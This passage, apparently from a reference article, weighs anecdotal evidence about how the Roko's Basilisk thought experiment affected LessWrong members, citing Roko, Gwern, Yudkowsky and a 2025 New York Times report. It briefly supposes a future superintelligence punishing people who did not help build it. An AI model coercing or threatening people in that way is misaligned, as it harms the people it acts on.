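In his post, Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute, the research charity that Yudkowsky had co-founded, was so worried by the idea of such punishment that they had terrible nightmares. That person wished to remain anonymous. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* describes "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. The worried user's posts show that the idea could still frighten somebody fifteen years later. This user also claimed that it deeply disturbed large numbers of people, but gave no count.

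Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and long-standing member of LessWrong, had a different impression, writing that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". He found it funny that so many people claimed to know whom the idea affected and how, without knowing any such person. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that, as far as he knew, the basilisk did not work and had never harmed anyone in the way the argument predicts.

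In 2025, Christopher Beam reported in the *New York Times* on Ziz LaSota, a former participant in the community around LessWrong. He wrote that members of the community were asking whether their ideas had played a role in six deaths linked to LaSota and her followers. These were allegations, and they do not show that the basilisk caused anything.

All of this evidence is anecdotal, and a survey might not be more reliable. The organiser of one LessWrong survey warned that a single troll could distort its totals by claiming to believe in the basilisk and to have given the charity a million dollars. Nobody appears to have measured whether the idea has made anyone work harder to build a superintelligence or to prevent one. The experiments on reward and punishment do not answer this question, because participants could not prevent the punisher from existing.
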